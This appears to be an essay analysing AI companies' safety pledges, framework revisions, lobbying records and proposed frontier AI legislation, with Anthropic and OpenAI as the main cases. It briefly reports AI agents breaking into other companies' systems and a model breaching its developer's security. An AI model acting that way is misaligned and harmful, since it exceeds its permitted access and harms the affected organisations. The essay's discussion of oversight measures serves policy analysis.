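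We cannot infer the cost of the delay from the stock market. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which looks odd if investors thought the delay expensive. But the same essay described how Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and Mynavi News links that passage to a fall in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday. Investors may have reacted more to the news about software than to the delay.

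Amodei claims a longer record of sacrifice, writing in a passage quoted by thezvi that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Readers cannot check this, or OpenAI's claim about September, without figures. Anthropic's delay is still better evidence than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic was not responding to a specific emergency and outsiders can look again in January.

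### Three frameworks and their escape clauses

A policy could bind a company for longer than a delay, which ends when training resumes. The main attempt to write such a policy began at Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic committed not to release a model that had become too dangerous until adequate safeguards were in place, and to pause training if necessary. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ, but under all three policies the developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and decides in advance what safeguards those abilities would require.

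All three companies later loosened their commitments. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model in May 2025 without having fully done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the company had originally promised detailed tests for early warning signs as well.

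The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention that the promise had been removed, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did. A public promise constrains a company only if people notice when it is broken, and few people compare versions of a policy line by line.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor covered the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish safety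 roadmaps and regular risk reports.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax the requirements in its framework if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was relaxing the requirements, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It also said it would remain more protective than the other developer. In August 2026, on the day it announced its first pause, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. Axios reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

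In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards do much less good if only one developer adopts them, and that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company had already called its first version exploratory, so it had less to withdraw.

These conditions make sense in an assurance game. However, if every developer may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless company can free all the others to do so without breaking their word. The wording of the condition therefore matters. OpenAI's requirement to announce that it is relaxing its safeguards gives critics a specific event to watch for, which a general statement that adoption may depend on others does not.

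Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends frameworks that companies expect to rewrite, comparing them to early versions of a product. He argues that researchers could take decades to understand the risks of AI thoroughly, so companies should try out rough commitments, notice what goes wrong and improve them. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and resolve open questions, rather than at how rigorous the first version was. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, but his argument does not depend on taking anyone's word.

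Learning from experience is a good reason to change the definition of ASL-4, since a company may find that its old categories sorted models poorly. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause pledge, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen the danger of stopping alone. Dropping the pledge also changed what Anthropic had committed to do, while better tests would have changed only how it measured risk. Anthropic could reply that in 2023 it still hoped governments or rivals would follow its example closely enough to make a pause worthwhile.

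The withdrawal also shows how loosely the pledge had bound Anthropic. The company had received credit for the pledge for more than two years before dropping it. Critics objected, but any damage to its reputation did not stop it from completing the largest stock market listing on record nine months later. Yet in November it delayed pretraining, though its revised policy did not firmly promise to. Neither the pledge nor its removal was a good guide to what the company would do.

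### What companies did after 2023

The best measurements of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises concern an earlier set of commitments to the White House. Seven companies made these eight commitments in July 2023, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

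OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was about 53%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits the rest of their results. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and none met all three. If the two remaining companies met one each, the average is 16.7%. Bounties for outsiders who report faults also scored low, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

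Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants customers will describe its product's abilities anyway, so keeping that promise isn't evidence of its sincerity. The highest average, 92.2% for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, is also misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and could satisfy the commitment without doing anything.

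These scores measure disclosure, so a company could do good work in secret and score zero. That is a serious limitation for security, where publishing too much can help thieves. The researchers also didn't try to establish what each company would have done without the commitments, so a company could have scored 83% without changing anything it did.

Early signatories scored 69.0% on average, and those who joined in September 2023 scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early group's business practices suited the commitments better. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for large developers, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average. Forum membership therefore fits the scores better than the date of signing does, though this is weak evidence because Inflection is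 the only early signatory outside the forum.

The White House didn't ask for progress reports, so companies didn't have to explain missed commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after signing, companies publish an account of what they have done, with enough detail for outsiders to verify it.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is more specific about how companies should organise themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An outsider can still apply the six-month test. By the end of March 2027, each company should be able to name its auditor and committee members and say what the auditor was allowed to examine.

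### From a post to a statute

The table ranks these devices by what a company would lose if it went back on its word.

| Device | Example | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|
| Social media post | Altman on pacing | Some embarrassment |
| Voluntary agreement with a government | The 2023 commitments, the Accord | Bad publicity and official displeasure |
| The company's own published policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | Criticism from staff, customers and researchers, unless the company amends the policy first |
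| Contract with an outside organisation | Agreements with evaluators | Whatever the contract provides, and possibly a public resignation |
| Statute with modest fines | California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Statute with fines tied to turnover | The European Union's AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Power to block a model | Amodei's proposed legislation | The release itself |

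The boundaries in the table are less firm than they look. American regulators can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, even if its promises were voluntary. Now that Anthropic is listed, its shareholders can also sue over false statements that affected its share price. But courts tend to dismiss cases that rest on vague aspirations. Amodei's promise at the Nasdaq to take "as long as is necessary" would be hard to sue over, while a false statement that pretraining had not begun would be much riskier legally.

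SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of a company's own policy legally binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and face penalties if they don't comply with it. They can still weaken the framework without penalty, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A fine can also be too small to deter a company. If releasing a model a month early is worth $500 million, a company that cares only about money will do it and pay the $1 million Californian fine, even if it is certain to be caught. If the company has worldwide sales of $50 billion, the European maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion. A 50% chance of paying that is an expected loss of $750 million, which makes the early release no longer worthwhile. Losing a team of researchers over a broken promise could easily cost the company more than the Californian fine, so a voluntary policy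 may sometimes constrain a company more than a statute does.

Amodei's proposal would let an agency block a model as well as subject the company to fines, so the company could not simply pay to go ahead. His support for such a law puts little burden on Anthropic until Congress passes it. If the law passed, Anthropic could no longer remove the obligation by revising a document, as it did in February.

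## When the rule also serves the company that asks for it

A law that turned Anthropic's promises into obligations would bind its rivals too. If compliance costs them more than it costs Anthropic, the company may gain an advantage over them. An outsider judging a call for regulation therefore needs to know what the rule would cost everyone else.

### Why firms ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A favour to an industry costs each member of the public too little to be worth fighting, while the firms gain enough to pay for lobbyists. Stigler thought established firms would usually rather control who enters the market than receive a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board,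 which had not admitted a new major American airline since its creation in 1938.

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to a large company's cost of serving each customer and $4 to its smaller rivals' cost. If the market price then rises by $2, the large company earns $1 more on every customer it keeps. Fixed costs often weigh more on smaller companies in this way. A $20 million audit takes 4% of revenue from a company with $500 million in sales, but only 0.04% from one with $50 billion.

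Bruce Yandle, a former economist at the Federal Trade Commission, described the politics of such rules in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws, which closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public, so the bootleggers didn't need to make one. An AI company can play both parts, since its chief executive may believe a safety rule is right while its finance department expects the rule to bring in customers.

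In the earlier signalling example, pausing a model cost a strategic company 14 and earned it credit worth only 10, so it would not pause. Suppose it asks instead for a law that makes every developer pause. The law still costs it 14, but the burden on its rivals is worth 8 to it, so its net cost is 6. With credit worth 10, it gains 4 by asking. Support for the law therefore does not separate strategic companies from sincere ones.

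If the burden on rivals were worth 15 to the company, it would ask for the law even if it got no credit and cared nothing about safety. Anyone who imagines the credit gone should therefore also ask whether the company would still profit from the law.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The American chemical company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the evidence but publicly promised to stop production if reputable science showed a danger to health. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1980 DuPont helped form an industry alliance that opposed further limits.

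In 1986 the alliance and DuPont publicly backed an international limit. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, so the evidence had changed. American producers also feared that their government would again act alone and leave European competitors free to keep producing CFCs. In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

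When three senators reminded DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, of the company's old promise, he replied on 4 March 1988 that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont had a commercial reason to want the rule. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in about 2% of its sales. Few customers would switch to much more expensive substitutes unless the law made them, and DuPont was well placed to supply those substitutes. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more weight on the threat of American regulation than on any lead in substitutes. Either way, DuPont needed a rule that also covered its foreign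 competitors.

The rule worked. Governments tightened it into a ban, which took effect in industrial countries in 1996. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. But some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

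### Philip Morris and the FDA

When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, joined its rivals in challenging the claim in court. The Supreme Court ruled for the industry five to four in March 2000, holding that Congress had never given the agency that power. That year Philip Morris began saying it would support a law giving the FDA some authority, and it later lobbied for one.

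Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied Philip Morris's internal documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005). They found that the company's bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. Managers hoped that regulation would make the company look legitimate and help it in lawsuits. The company's own documents therefore show a reputational strategy, but regulation also gave it a competitive advantage. Philip Morris sold about half the cigarettes in the country, and advertising restrictions make it harder for smaller brands to win over a leader's customers. Competitors called the bill to regulate tobacco the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-selling brand.

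Congress passed the law in 2009 with the support of leading health campaigners, the Baptists of this case. It banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes and descriptions such as "light", and required new products to go through FDA review. But cigarettes already on sale by February 2007 could stay on the market, and the law does not let the FDA ban cigarettes altogether or reduce their nicotine to zero. Menthol was exempt from the flavour ban. The FDA proposed to prohibit it in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, though taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes also contributed to the fall.

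Both companies expected to gain, so that cannot explain why one rule achieved so much more than the other. DuPont eventually supported abolishing its own product, which it could afford to lose, while Philip Morris supported a law that kept its main product legal. A reader would have learned more by checking how each rule would affect the company's biggest source of income than by asking only whether the company stood to benefit.

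### The cartel charge

Trump answered Amodei's September essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former adviser, was more specific, telling the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Erick Erickson says that Anthropic's own Claude wrote most of the column, so its facts need checking, but its arguments can still be judged on their merits. One argument is that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb and a start-up cannot. Liability for damage grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more, and Erickson complains that the September essay left it out.

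A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit what they supply to earn more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing AI development would have this effect. Developers lose money because each must spend heavily to keep up with the others. If they all slowed down together, they could spend less without fear of being overtaken. The article compares this with plans from the Depression, when the president of General Electric wanted trade associations to keep prices high.

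In the September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That promise fits both interpretations, because a careful company in an assurance game needs to know that restraint won't ruin it, and a cartel gives its members the same reassurance. Outsiders can tell the two apart by looking at what the companies agree about and who decides. An agreement to finish security tests before training leaves companies free to compete on price, while an agreement on release dates for models that have already passed their tests would protect profits without adding safety. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, and the case for it depends on how narrow it is.

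The other alleged victims are the makers of open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. These models often compete with Claude and ChatGPT on price. According to Townhall, they trail the best closed models by about four months, and Meta would have the most to lose from a federal approval process. The American Conservative adds that Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered the work. A rule that restricted open models could therefore take away a useful defensive tool as well as reduce competition.

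The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which Sinha, in The New Indian Express, calls "a hole" in the regulatory capture argument. A company does not usually control a government that is punishing it. But Stigler's theory is about what happens to an agency over many years, and Amodei wants a civilian standards body, not the Pentagon, to oversee pacing.

### METR and its connections to the industry

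Sacks also says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is not independent because it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If that were true, a law requiring evaluators could give Anthropic a friendly examiner and its competitors a hostile one.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in the same research centre as some of those employees (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable connections could not legally audit a client. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its staff include former employees of both companies and of Anthropic.

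METR says it is funded by donations and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them. According to Infobae, METR refuses donations from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. This rule seems to have been looser in the past. In *elizabethbarnes s quick takes*, an appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual laboratory employees, but not from senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

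The best-known allegation is that METR is funded by the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an investor in Anthropic. The claim comes from a social media post, which Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported without checking. Moskovitz has confirmed that his foundation holds his Anthropic shares, and says he gets no personal benefit from them. The allegation would matter if it were true, because a donor whose foundation gains from Anthropic's success would be supporting the company's examiner.

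The confirmed ties connect METR to the leading developers in general, so they are a stronger reason to worry that it will be too gentle with all of them than that it would favour Anthropic over OpenAI. Sinha notes that a bank's examiners work for the supervisor, not the bank. An agency could address either problem in a similar way, by employing AI evaluators or assigning them to companies. It could also keep METR from evaluating Anthropic if it found their connection too close.

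### Who would have to comply

Amodei's main reply is that the rules would spare small companies, because the regulation Anthropic has supported "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". An objection published in HotAir is that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The best current models take about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and the laws in California and New York start at 10^26.

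The figure would cover fewer developers under the framework Anthropic published in June. According to The Decoder, that framework would apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earned $50 million and spent $200 million on research would be exempt. Whether the draft bill kept the revenue or spending condition therefore matters more than the number of operations.

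Aiming rules at large companies can serve the public interest. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models, because computing-power thresholds soon go out of date and a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model. American law already regulates whole companies in insurance and finance, where risky products also change quickly.

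A size threshold does not fully answer the capture charge, however. A start-up with $50 million in revenue is no immediate danger to Anthropic. Incumbents worry more about a competitor nearing $500 million, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious rival. Legislators could soften this by phasing in the duties as a company grows.

OpenAI offers a similar assurance. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wants the requirements to apply to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier. He says frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", since most open models compete on cost and control.

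But this exempts open models only while they remain behind the frontier. If the law sets a fixed capability threshold and open models are four months behind, they will reach it four months after closed models do. Their developers may then find the safety requirements harder to meet, because users can remove safeguards from downloaded weights and nobody can recall the copies. That burden would reflect a real difference in risk, but closed developers would still benefit from it. If the threshold instead rose with the best models, open developers would stay below it and gain on the companies that had to slow down.

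### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) named five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The last column of the table is an inference about their effects, not part of his proposal.

| Principle | What it would require | Who would probably bear most of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before a developer trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it | Developers that assess only released models |
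| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed bodies, and a power to block dangerous models | The developer whose model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier developer | Developers that have not admitted any |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors | Developers that rely most on AI for research |
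| Pacing | Safety standards that depend on capability, and a power to block training or use | The first developer to reach each level, and makers of open models |

Risk assessments would require little extra work from Anthropic, since it has already begun to assess internal training and use, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A developer could also comply with this rule in form only. thezvi notes that Anthropic already has one framework to comply with Californian law and another as its own policy, and doubts that legislators could specify a report that a reluctant company couldn't easily game.

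Requiring embedded evaluators would also add little burden for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with some. The burden would fall on companies that have resisted, such as Meta if it has no comparable arrangement. A competitive motive is therefore easiest to suspect with this principle. But a sincere company would also want a law that requires laggards to do what careful companies already do.

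The power to block a model is different because Anthropic could lose a product to it. Amodei would let the authorities stop internal training as well as commercial release. An agency would set capability levels with matching safety standards, and could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no immediate danger. The company with the most advanced model would face each standard first. Anthropic might still gain if its security were better than its rivals', since the agency would block their models and allow its own.

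The waiting period could hurt Anthropic most. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, has criticised the company because Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. A company that finished three much more capable models a year, and had to wait 75 days before using each one for AI research, would do that research without its newest model for 225 days of the year. It could still use the previous model, so it would not lose all of that time. Competitors that rely less on AI for research would lose less.

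Who would have to wait depends on how the law defines "more capable." Anthropic's 14-day trial covers only models that advance the state of the art, according to Mynavi News. If the law used the same definition, a company in second place could match the leader without waiting, so the leader would carry nearly the whole burden. If the law instead compared each model with its developer's previous one, every company would have to wait, and Anthropic would keep more of its lead.

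Amodei also answers the complaint about liability. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new rules. This would deny Anthropic a legal protection that regulated firms often seek, but it would add no liability beyond what existing law imposes.

Amodei pairs the five principles with measures against China. InfoCom lists a block on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to remote access to data centres from China, and stricter action against distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Nearly all of this burden would fall on competitors, many of which offer cheap open models. Amodei argues that the United States can be careful only if it stays ahead. Without such controls, rules that bind only American developers would give Chinese ones an advantage, so a sincere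 company could want both the principles and the controls. If Congress passed the principles without the controls and Anthropic still supported them, that would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

Some of Anthropic's conduct does not fit the theory of raising rivals' costs. In a reply to Calvin, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei says that the company's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and that competitors use this as a selling point against Anthropic. He also says the company refuses to sell to companies controlled from China. These measures impose nothing on other American developers, so Anthropic cannot have adopted them to burden its rivals, though it may still have wanted credit for them.

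### The provision that hurts most

The signalling example suggests a way to examine a package like Amodei's. Suppose the law, which costs a strategic company 14 and brings it a benefit of 8, has two provisions. Audits cost the company 2 and bring it a benefit of 7 by burdening its rivals. A power to block models costs it 12 and brings a benefit of 1. With credit worth 10, the company ends up 4 ahead if it supports the whole law, but 15 ahead if it can drop the blocking power and still get the credit. It will therefore praise regulation in general while its lobbyists work to remove or weaken the blocking power. A company that valued the safety from the blocking power at 12 would want to keep it, since that provision alone would leave the company 1 ahead.

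To judge a company, then, we should ask whether it backs the provisions that put it at the greatest disadvantage to its rivals. Its support counts for more when the text is specific and, unlike the oil producers' carbon tax, has a real chance of becoming law. Opposing such a provision does not prove bad faith, since the provision may be badly designed, but the company should then be able to offer a version that achieves the same goal.

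Anthropic does well on this test in Amodei's essay, where he endorses both the blocking power and a waiting period several times longer than the one his company is trying. It does less well in the draft bill it circulated in Congress, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argues that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model at once and defend the decision afterwards. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power could be abused and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the power is never used. He has a point about abuse, but the compromise would weaken the provision that could block one of Anthropic's own products.

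OpenAI's September statement also gives a mixed result. Lehane proposed requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly in writing if their model breaks through its security and gains material access to its systems. OpenAI had as much reason as any company to fear such a duty after the break-in at Hugging Face and the hijacking of the German website. But he did not ask for a regulator that could order OpenAI to stop, only for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

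## Whether the company's lobbying agrees with its announcement

A company can praise regulation in public while its lobbyists ask for a looser definition, a later start date or action by a different legislature. An outsider can check for this by comparing what the company said about regulation in general with what it did about particular bills, and when.

Supporting a bill costs a company most while legislators are undecided. Suppose a law would cost the company $100 million. If its endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 60%, endorsing the bill costs $10 million on average. If the endorsement raises the chance from 98% to 99%, the average cost is $1 million. Endorsing the bill after the governor has signed it costs nothing. A general call for legislation also costs little, because a law that nobody has drafted is unlikely to pass whatever the company says.

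### OpenAI before September 2026

In May 2023, Altman asked Congress for an agency to license AI and for independent audits, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*, published two years later. Congress had no such bill to vote on at the time.

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category of the European Union's AI Act, which carries demanding duties. About a week after his Senate appearance, Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, and then said it had no plans to leave. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since OpenAI argued that the risk lay in particular uses of GPT-3, and Altman wanted licences for much stronger models. But the company asked for stricter rules in the United States,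 where no vote was coming, than in Europe, where legislators were already negotiating a law.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, came closer to what Altman had described. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. In August, shortly before the final vote, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed the bill, arguing that such rules were a federal matter and that it would drive engineers out of California. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. Newsom vetoed it in September. Kwon's preference for federal rules matched Altman's testimony, but Congress was not close to passing any, so in practice his position meant no binding rule that year.

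By March 2025 OpenAI was no longer asking for binding federal rules either. In a submission to the White House, Lehane (2025) proposed that AI companies work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, participants would get protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. He told Axios that there had been a "vibe shift", and that the biggest risk might be missing the opportunity.

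Lehane gave two explanations for the new position. He said that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going", and that companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they were deploying AI. OpenAI reconsidered once its agents started breaking into other companies' systems, as we would expect if that comfort was the real reason. The administration's position doesn't explain the reversal, because Trump was still against new rules in September 2026.

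California and New York each passed a milder law in 2025. That August, while legislators were still working on California's SB 53, Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had made safety agreements with the federal government or signed the European Union's code of practice. Newsom signed the bill in September without a general exemption of that kind. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and OpenAI then expressed support for it.

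OpenAI was also in a legal dispute with some of its critics. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* cited an NBC News finding that the company had subpoenaed more non-profits than previously known, looking unsuccessfully for links to Musk, who was suing it. One recipient was Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private communications about the bill. Kwon defended the subpoenas as part of the lawsuit, but OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said the one to Encode "doesn't seem great".

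The company's position had changed again by the following summer. In a policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) expressed support for SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar measure in Illinois, SB 315. It also wanted Congress to require the government's AI testing centre to evaluate the most capable models. Once such a federal framework existed, OpenAI would support pre-empting state laws on the same risks.

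OpenAI published that agenda more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so neither the break-in nor the publicity around it can explain all of the company's return to binding rules. Anthropic's lead on federal law is also narrower than before, since both companies published proposals in June, although Anthropic's were far more detailed.

### The statement of 9 September

In September Lehane went further and called for mandatory national regulation. He also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before. He wrote that the company had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen".

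His explanation fits some of the bills better than others. AB 1864 covers screening orders for synthetic genes, which matters more if AI can help more people design a dangerous organism. SB 813 and AB 1405 cover independent assessors and auditors. Competent assessors become more important as models become more capable, but Altman had asked for independent audits in 2023, so OpenAI did not need a jump in capabilities to see their value. The jump may explain why the company stopped waiting for Congress, though Lehane still preferred federal requirements and presented SB 813 as useful without them. SB 1119, on companion chatbots for children and teenagers, has little to do with frontier capabilities. Lehane gave other reasons for supporting it, mainly that it built on protections OpenAI already offered young users.

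SB 1119 is also the only one of the four that clearly places duties on a company like OpenAI, including age checks, risk assessments and independent audits. The other three deal with assessors, auditors and makers of synthetic genes, so OpenAI had to accept very little to endorse them.

Lehane did not say which of the bills OpenAI had previously declined to endorse, or what it had done about them. A company that "did not endorse" a bill may have stayed silent or worked to defeat it. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four. If so, the admission was true but incomplete. A fuller one would have named those bills and withdrawn the arguments OpenAI had made against them.

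He cited the new model Astra, early signs that AI was speeding up research, and an essay by Pachocki as reasons for urgency. But he left out the most obvious new evidence, the Hugging Face incident, even when he proposed a duty to report break-ins by AI models. The omission is understandable because the company faces investigations and possible lawsuits, but it makes the change of mind harder to check.

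Lehane did not name a federal bill either. He wrote that several serious proposals were "taking shape" in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". One such proposal, the FRONTIER Act, had been before the House for seven weeks. A company may have good reason not to choose between bills while lawmakers are still negotiating them. But Lehane also wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December and warned against holding out for a perfect text, so it was odd that he did not say which bill would be acceptable. Six days later, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement but not the whole bill.

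All four California bills had passed the legislature by 9 September, so OpenAI's endorsement could not win them any votes. It also came too late to sway Newsom on SB 813 and AB 1405. He signed both that day, or the day before according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The endorsement could still matter for the other two. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 after much of the industry opposed it. Transformer reported that in October 2025 he also vetoed AB 1064, a child-safety bill that critics thought too broad. Support from the maker of ChatGPT would make it harder to argue that SB 1119 was unworkable. The endorsements may also influence other states. Lehane wanted states to adopt common safeguards that Congress could later turn into national law. Critics could also quote the endorsements if OpenAI later backs a federal law that would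 displace any of these measures.

OpenAI has also taken positions that were more useful to legislators. Lehane listed its support for independent audits in a Massachusetts bill still under consideration. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI had already pushed to toughen a California law it originally opposed, apparently SB 53. These positions are better evidence that OpenAI's lobbying has changed than any of the endorsements of bills already on the governor's desk, because the outcomes were still open and the changes would place duties on OpenAI itself.

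### Anthropic's record on the same bills

In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe and to have much less power to enforce safety standards before one. It also opposed the creation of a new state office for frontier models. Legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. His letter fell short of an endorsement, but he sent it before the final vote, in the same week that OpenAI opposed the bill.

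The amendments weakened the state's power to intervene early, and early intervention could have disrupted Anthropic's own plans. The federal draft that the company circulated in 2026 would also have limited the government, by requiring a court's approval to block a model. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the science was too immature for officials to prescribe standards, and in 2026 that a government might abuse the power. But a company that opposed early intervention for commercial reasons would have asked for much the same limits.

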